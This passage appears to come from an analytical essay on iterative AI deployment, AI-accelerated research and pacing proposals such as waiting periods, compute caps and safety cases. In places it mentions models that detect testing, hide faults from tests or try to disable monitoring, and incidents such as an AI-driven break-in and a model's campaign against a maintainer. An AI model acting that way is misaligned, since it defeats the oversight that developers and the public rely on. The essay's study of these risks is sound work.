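| Holism: the whole course of events matters, not just the first failure | The comparison of first failures | The reasoning about one climb applies equally to every later climb |

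They add that AI might strengthen safety as fast as it increases danger, but that safety would eventually lapse for a time, and a later lapse would do more damage.

The total risk depends heavily on how many steps are taken. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of failure, or 5% with safety measures. A failure at the first step does two units of harm, the harm from a failure doubles with each further step, and progress stops at the first failure.

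| Planned length of climb | Chance of failure without and with safety | Expected harm without and with safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 65% and 40% | 89 and 68 |
| 20 steps | 88% and 64% | 31,900 and 41,800 |

Safety measures make failure less likely over both ten and twenty steps, but they reduce the expected harm over ten and increase it over twenty. At about 15 steps, they leave the expected harm unchanged. So the argument can work even when failure isn't certain, provided that harm grows fast enough and the climb continues. The philosophers acknowledge that it stops working if the climber can stop at a safe height, or once the harm reaches a maximum.

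Iterative deployment most resembles a form of holism in which people learn from failures. The philosophers' reply to this form of holism is weak, because the reasoning about one climb applies to the next only if nobody has learned anything that makes the next one safer. They have a better reason for doubt, which is that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. They admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a severe first failure would end the climbing for good.

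Cappelen and colleagues concede that a higher climb may still be safer overall if handles are fixed to the cliff, because handles make a fall less likely and the climber can also grab them on the way down. The ability to shut a model down resembles these handles. A patch that removes a model's visible misbehaviour but leaves the cause in place is closer to chalk, which improves the climber's grip but doesn't help once the climber is falling.

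### What a good record is worth

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of a plan gives the wrong total if success at the early stages is evidence about the later ones. This calculation can make any long plan look hopeless. For example, a plan with 24 stages, each with a 95% chance of success, would have only a 29% chance overall. But a team that keeps anticipating problems while the stakes are low gives people some reason to expect that it will anticipate the serious ones too.

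Suppose a team foresees either 95% or 60% of new problems, and the two rates are equally likely. If the team foresees the first ten problems, the chance that its rate is 95% rises from 50% to 99%. But if it fails to foresee the first problem, that chance falls from 50% to 11%.

A team that fixes every problem only after it appears doesn't earn this kind of confidence, however good its repairs are. Its past problems all came as surprises, which suggests that the next one will too. By this standard, the four failures of 2025 and 2026 count against the organisations involved, since none of them had predicted what its models would do.

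Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence about systems that can resist correction.

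## Could automated AI research leave too little time to check each step?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI. It is a problem for iterative deployment because checking a model takes time, and the faster a developer improves its models, the more progress it makes before each check is finished.

If the pace of progress doubles, a developer that keeps its release schedule makes the step between releases twice as large, and one that releases twice as often has half as long to check each model. A developer could also keep its schedule but build an extra model between releases for only its staff to use. Each step is then as small as before, but the public sees only every second model and doesn't find out how the others behaved.

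### An eight-week check

Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to check a model: two for testing, four for limited use by staff, and two for fixing faults and retesting. The table shows how far the developer's research advances in that time if work on the next model continues.

| Pace of progress | Progress during an eight-week check, in months at today's pace | Longest check that spans only 1.8 of those months |
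|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.8 | 8 weeks |
| Twice today's | 3.7 | 4 weeks |
| Four times today's | 7.4 | 2 weeks |
| Ten times today's | 18.4 | 5.6 days |

Test scores give a rough idea of how far models could advance in eight weeks. Anthropic's models used to gain about 16 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index, and they have recently improved almost twice as fast. At the recent pace, they gain about five points in eight weeks. If that pace quadrupled, they would gain about 19, which is more than the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

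The developer could stop and wait for the result, but waiting takes up a larger share of each development cycle as research speeds up. If a developer now spends 16 weeks building a model and eight checking it, the check takes up a third of the cycle. If AI makes the building four times as fast, the eight-week check takes up two-thirds, and a developer that waits for it releases a model every 12 weeks instead of every four. Managers will want to shorten the check because it has become the main thing slowing releases.

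### How much faster is research already?

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and their work was equivalent to that of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

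METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on how the scores are analysed. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models. Some speed-up looks likely, but the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is large for anyone planning a testing schedule.

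Few people had planned for either figure. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt, one of the closest outside observers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If a developer had used that forecast to decide how long its checks should take, its models would have advanced much further than planned during each one.

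### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

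If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have had a much larger effect on the researchers' own work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from using more compute to train models and partly from better methods. If each used to supply half the progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

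Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra's simple model gives experiments and labour equal weight, so with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner when they work faster, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. On this account, it took ten times the labour to get twice the progress, so people have more time to check the results than they would if progress had sped up as much as labour grew.

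Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

If AI triples labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55). If the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast. Going by the exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% the same way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but a company can also speed up progress by spending more on experiments.

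The division assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The disagreement may be partly about how to assign credit, since the extra compute was worth having only because AI had made the researchers faster. Either way, the total pace determines how long a check can take. But if compute accounts for much of the speedup, the pace depends on something that a company can count and a government could limit.

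### Evidence from individual tasks

OpenAI has measured its agents' research work more directly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

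This unevenness limits the overall gain. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the other half, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Progress could speed up sharply when agents become good at the remaining half. If they made that half ten times as fast too, the whole job would go from 1.8 to ten times as fast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial covered only one task, which was well suited to AI because a program's speed is easy to measure. The comparison is still useful because both groups had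 AI, so it measures what a newer model adds to research when people already have an older one.

Measures of activity give larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 days of work for each day a human researcher worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves improve, which is what a testing schedule depends on.

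### When did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's account of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

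In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

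In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

If METR's suspicion about July is right, nearly four months passed before Anthropic declared the threshold met. At twice the old pace, that is almost eight months of progress. The company was tracking the right quantity and the evidence was close to the threshold, so the delay wasn't obviously negligent. But the further a company is past a threshold for fast progress, the more progress happens while its staff decide whether they have crossed it.

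### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Whether the loop leads to explosive progress or only a modest speedup depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to find.

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained this with a small example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers. The findings double the efficiency of its software, so the same computers can now run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months, so progress speeds up even though discoveries have become harder to make. If it takes eight papers, the copies need four months, and progress slows.

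The table continues both cases, with the number of papers rising by the same factor each time, and adds one that lies between them.

| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed rise by a third each time | Papers needed double each time | Papers needed rise 2⅔-fold each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.0 months | 3.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Third | 1.3 months | 3.0 months | 5.3 months |
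| Fourth | 0.9 months | 3.0 months | 7.1 months |
| Fifth | 0.6 months | 3.0 months | 9.5 months |

If each doubling needs only a third more papers than the last, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into nine months. An eight-week check that began after the fourth doubling would still be running when all the remaining doublings had finished. Infinitely many doublings can't happen, so something would have to slow the process down, but the slowdown might come after progress had become too fast for the checks.

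There is little evidence on which column applies. Davidson cites research by Epoch on programs that recognise images. Between 2014 and 2016, doubling their efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the previous doubling, a result just on the accelerating side of the middle column. He stresses that the data are very noisy and may not apply to other kinds of AI.

Davidson thinks the need to run experiments is the strongest limit on the pace of research. Many ideas in machine learning need tests that run for weeks on expensive computers, and millions of clever researchers can't make them finish sooner. Some economists expect such bottlenecks to limit the increase in pace to two- or threefold, however much labour AI supplies. Davidson replies that a huge workforce would find ways to get more from each experiment, such as catching bugs before a run starts, stopping it once the answer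 is clear, and analysing the results more thoroughly. Anthropic's doubling is within the economists' limit, so it doesn't settle the argument. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so the doubling came well before full automation.

Training time also slows progress, which helps safety testing. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, developers would have at least three months to study the old model. Davidson gives two reasons not to rely on this. First, once methods improve fast enough, a developer can cut training from three months to one, use a third of the compute, and more than make up the loss with methods it discovers in the meantime. Second, many improvements don't need a new training run. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and better tools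 and prompts may take none. These are also the changes a developer is most likely to consider too minor for a full check.

In the scenario that worried Davidson most, software progress runs ten times as fast as it did in 2023. Training methods would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year, roughly enough to go from GPT-2 to something close to GPT-4, and about four times as efficient in eight weeks. Anthropic's first safety policy called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. If a round of tests took eight weeks, the next would be due about when it finished, even if the company used no extra hardware.

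Davidson and Tom Houlden built a fuller model at the research organisation Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when AI can fully automate AI research. The outcome depends on how large the initial speed-up is, how steeply returns diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years'. During an eight-week check, AI would advance by five and a half months of ordinary progress at a rate of three years' progress a year, or by a year and a half at a rate of ten.

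The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) uses a multiplier for how much AI systems speed up research on better methods. The multiplier rises as AI passes milestones such as matching the best human programmers. On 10 November 2026, the group sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

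Those forecasts rely heavily on one company's scores over about twelve months. If the doubling came mostly from Anthropic giving its researchers more compute, it would compound much more slowly, because computers cost money and take time to build. But a developer could run short of time for checks even without an explosion. Going from twice the old pace to four times it would be modest in either group's model, and it would halve the time available for each check.

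### Steps that outsiders don't see

Public releases are a good guide to a developer's steps only if the developer releases most of what it builds. Suppose it releases model A, uses an unreleased model B to help build model C, and then releases C. Outsiders comparing A with C will see one large step, even though the developer took two smaller ones. The developer may have checked both steps carefully, or neither.

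In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warned that an AI developer could keep its most capable systems to itself and use them to automate its research. AI could then become much more capable without the public or the government noticing, and a system that the developer had failed to align could influence its successors. They recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and tell governments about that use.

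Unreleased models have already changed estimates of how fast AI is improving. Adding the internal models in METR's assessment raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that hard to argue. A public record of OpenAI's releases would likewise have omitted the prototype behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

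Internal use also produces less of some kinds of evidence, such as evidence of rare failures. Suppose 2,000 staff each start 25 sessions a day with an unreleased model, for a total of 50,000 daily sessions. A failure that happens once in 10 million sessions would occur about once every 200 days. In a public product with 100 million sessions a day, it would occur about ten times a day. If AI progress were four times as fast as it is today, those 200 days would bring more than two years of progress at today's pace. Large numbers of agents could produce more sessions inside the company, but those sessions would provide evidence only if a person or another program examined them.

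On the other hand, a small internal trial exposes fewer people to harm. Before any customer had access to OpenAI's long-running model, staff found serious faults that tests had missed. But a model that writes code for its successor on company servers is already in real use, even though it is unreleased, and if it were capable enough, that use could be the critical try.

Anthropic acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes reporting how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

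The METR assessment suggests what such access can achieve. Outsiders learned that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which they could not have established from public models. But Anthropic could redact whatever wasn't already public, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR noted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. The assessment also took eleven weeks. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about five months.

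### Can AI speed up the checking too?

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, it might do the same for the people who test models. A developer could then finish an eight-week check in a few days and keep its steps as small as before.

In August 2026 Anthropic published some encouraging evidence for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research on small models with public weights. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

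In the experiment, somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could try an idea, look at the score and try again. Developers checking a new model often don't have that advantage. OpenAI's main difficulty with GPT-4o's flattering update was that nobody had a test for sycophancy. An agent that is very good at lowering a score could also find methods that hide a fault from the test, which is what Wentworth feared human developers with a dashboard would do.

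Judging which safety research is worth doing seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so it may have had little or no skill at the task. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

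The experts may have mislabeled some cases, so a model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right. The result still matters because someone has to decide which tests would reveal anything about the next model and whether to believe reassuring test results. If AI can't do that reliably, people will have to do it at their usual speed, even as the models get faster.

Capability research also needs good judgement, so the same weakness may be slowing it down. But a developer who backs a bad idea for making a model more capable will usually find out soon, because the scores won't rise. A bad safety idea may still produce excellent scores, so AI that is good at trying many ideas but poor at choosing between them should help capability research more than safety research.

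AI might speed up only part of the eight-week check. If it made the tests and repairs ten times as fast, they would take about three days instead of four weeks, but limited use by staff would still take four weeks, so the whole check would take 4.4 weeks. If AI progress were four times as fast as today, the check would span about four months of progress at today's rate. That is much less than the original 7.4 months, but still more than twice the 1.8 months that the developer's check spans now. To get back to 1.8 months, the developer would have to cut the period of staff use to about eleven days.

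More agents working in parallel could replace some of that use, because they would run into rare failures sooner. They would help less with failures that take a long time to appear. If a model starts to forget its instructions on the third day of a task, it has to work for three days before anyone can see the failure. If its advice leads people into decisions they regret a year later, running more agents will not reveal the problem any sooner.

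Cotra compares the effect of AI on Anthropic's researchers to a time warp in which they get ten days for every day that passes outside. Safety researchers there can also gain this time if the company gives them enough compute. Customers, regulators and maintainers of third-party software do not get the extra time, and so far they have caught several failures that the companies missed.

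## Can the steps be kept small by rule or agreement?

A company that runs short of time to check its models could slow its research. During 2026, AI executives and researchers began to use the term "pacing" for limiting how fast frontier capability advances. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, contrasts pacing with a pause, in which progress stops and later resumes. Pacing means choosing a speed, then raising it when security is good and lowering it when institutions can't keep up. Leicht complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice.

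By early December there were several concrete proposals. They restrict different things, and a company could obey most of them and still take a large step.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | How capable a model may be before the company has shown that its safeguards work | Approach each limit as fast as it likes |
| Waiting period or deployment lag | Use of a new model in research on more capable models | Train the next model, and do research with older ones |
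| Research compute cap | The share of computing power that goes into making models more capable | Use its newest model for research |
| Safety case approval | Use of a model that auditors don't consider safe | Do research at full speed until a model fails to win approval |
| Delayed training run | The start date of one model's training | Keep improving its methods in the meantime |

### Why slow down and not stop?

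In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the speed of progress.

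Amodei's argument depends heavily on the third reason, and Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project rejects it. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower progress, and that the United States can't get those years without an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

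So the two sides differ mainly on how much time alignment research needs. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The proposals, including his own, can be judged by whether they would gain that much time.

### Limits that rise with the safeguards

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether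 people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by how well models predict text, the measure that Kaplan criticised for missing gains from reinforcement learning.

This proposal is the closest of them to iterative deployment, because a company would have to show that it can handle one level of capability before moving to the next. But a series of limits keeps the steps small only if the limits are close together. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that didn't comply. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is about right if each company decides for itself when a limit moves, but too harsh if an independent body makes the decision.

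Somebody also has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. One method is to require the company to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to halt development until it answers their concerns. Westover (2026) makes two main objections to this method in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

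One objection is that the rule would stop companies too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. This is unwise even for a driver who knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. A company on the verge of building a model too dangerous to deploy already has something worth stealing, and a thief could use it without an auditor's approval. Stopping at an unpredictable moment would also leave governments little time to negotiate.

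He also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on contestable judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. METR judged Anthropic's models low-risk mainly because of their limited abilities. This supports his objection, because that reason won't hold for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

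Westover also points out that if a bad test result can block a model, a company has a reason to avoid tests in which the model might misbehave, such as hacking exercises, and to keep the model away from the public. This problem is especially damaging to iterative deployment because both choices would deprive people of the evidence they need about the model's successor.

He wants a science of risk assessment, but he argues that companies should slow down without waiting for it, because the incidents of 2026 already show that full speed isn't safe. As a stopgap, he suggests simpler rules, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

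Simple rules have the opposite weakness, because they ignore what the tests find. A 60-day wait ends after 60 days even if the tests show the model trying to disable its monitoring. A developer needs both time to run the tests and an obligation to stop if the model fails them. Amodei's proposed law would in principle provide both, since he also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Westover's second objection would apply fully to that power.

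### A wait before a new model joins the research

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which would proceed without anyone intervening or understanding it.

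Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It won't use each new model that advances the frontier for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training that model.

The eight-week check described earlier would fit within a 60-day wait with four days to spare. A 14-day wait would cover only the first two weeks of testing and end before the limited use by staff, the stage that exposed the faults in OpenAI's long-running model. Amodei's rule permits such use because it restricts only one kind of work. Staff could still have the model do accounting or customer support and watch how it behaves.

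*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training can continue during the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

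The hash makes it harder for a company to cheat by testing one model and then using another. But if only safety testing is allowed during the wait, staff can't use the model for ordinary work until the wait ends. Tests alone would have to catch every problem before then, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten updates in a row that were each too small to trigger it. In annawang's version, a family of models comes under the rule as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. The comparison point stays the same while small gains add up, which prevents the kind of drift that produced the long chains of medical devices.

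The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also favours blocking internal deployment. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), he prefers this to moving computing power away from research, mostly as part of a system in which risk assessments decide what a company may do. Internal use is a sensible place to intervene because a hidden fault can first spread to a successor at that stage, which a rule covering only public releases would miss.

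But a block on internal use would not have prevented the worst incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos 5's campaign against a software maintainer both took place during tests, which every version of this rule allows. Developers would still need to secure the tests.

### How much time would a wait buy?

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how far a waiting period would push back two milestones.

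| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would achieve less. The figures are medians of very wide distributions.

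In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

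A simplified calculation shows why the delay can still exceed the wait. Suppose a company's newest model always makes research twice as fast as a model trained *d* days earlier would. If the company has to wait *w* days before using each new model, it works at 2^(−*w*/*d*) of the speed it could reach without the wait.

| Time for models to become twice as useful for research | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 60-day wait | Speed with a 90-day wait |
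|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 95% | 79% | 71% |
| 60 days | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| 14 days | 50% | 5% | 1% |

The wait has little effect while models improve slowly, but it would slow research a great deal if they began to improve very fast. Amodei calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even a 14-day wait would prevent the extreme case, in which models build a whole series of successors within a few weeks.

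The mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticises the offer of a 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days.

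Häggström's calculation is more favorable to Anthropic than the computer model is. He assumes that nothing improves during each wait, whereas Gould and Bostock let research continue with the previous model and get less than half his figure. He also suspects that six generations is far too many. A better estimate of the delay wouldn't change his mind, because he wants Anthropic to stop building such systems whatever its rivals do.

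For testing safety claims, though, the delay to a distant milestone matters less than whether the developer finishes checking each model before it helps build the next. A 60-day wait could ensure this even if it delayed superintelligence by only four months. But four months isn't long to solve a hard problem that the checks uncover.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and it moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that advance the frontier. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*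 (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the run that starts in January will use whatever Anthropic has learned since November. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) says that the final training run accounts for only about a tenth of the computing power that goes into AI research, so most of that research can continue while the run is delayed.

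The delay may therefore make the January model a bigger step than the November model would have been. Anthropic has illustrated a year's progress as a ninefold rise in effective compute, which is about 1.3-fold in six weeks, or about 1.7-fold at the doubled pace. Both are well below the fourfold rise that once triggered a new round of tests at the company, so the extra progress is probably manageable.

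### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the computing power a company uses for capabilities research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, 19% in serving customers and 4% in other research, such as safety. After the change, capabilities research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves AI) by about a year.

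That is the only estimate here that reaches Amodei's year or two. Larsen and Dean still think it is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to set up something more durable.

Research slows by a smaller proportion than its computing power is cut, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its baseline that the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power. Halving that computing power then reduces the pace to 71% of its original level, and cutting research's share of total computing power from 64% to 19% reduces it to about 54%.

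Slower growth in computing power might also have a lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theory in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. In two families of public models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, models trained with more computing power could complete longer tasks, in roughly the proportion the theory predicts. Those comparisons support the link, but they can't show how researchers would respond to a shortage of computing power.

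A cap depends on knowing what each computer is doing. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which companies would log every job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Each company would also publish descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had not classed as capabilities research.

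They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions better is safety work but also improves the product, and they would count such work towards the cap. They also worry that companies could misclassify jobs or do research on computers outside the system, sometimes without anyone intending to deceive. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

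Elifland and romeo compare caps with deployment lags, under which a company may use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier article from the same group, suggests a lag of nine months. A freeze is stricter still, because it sets a level of capability above which no model may do AI research. Elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has structural benefits and works better over the long term.

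The calculation for the waiting period suggests why. A waiting period has little effect until new models are much better researchers than old ones, while a cap takes effect as soon as a company switches its computers to other work. For iterative deployment, a waiting period also has the advantage of setting aside time to study each model, whereas a company under a cap could still use a new model to develop its successor the day training ends.

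### Does holding back make the next step larger?

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computers or better methods, that could produce a large jump in progress once someone uses it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that reaching AGI sooner could be safer because a smaller overhang of computing power would make the later stages more gradual. If so, holding back development to keep the steps small would make later steps larger.

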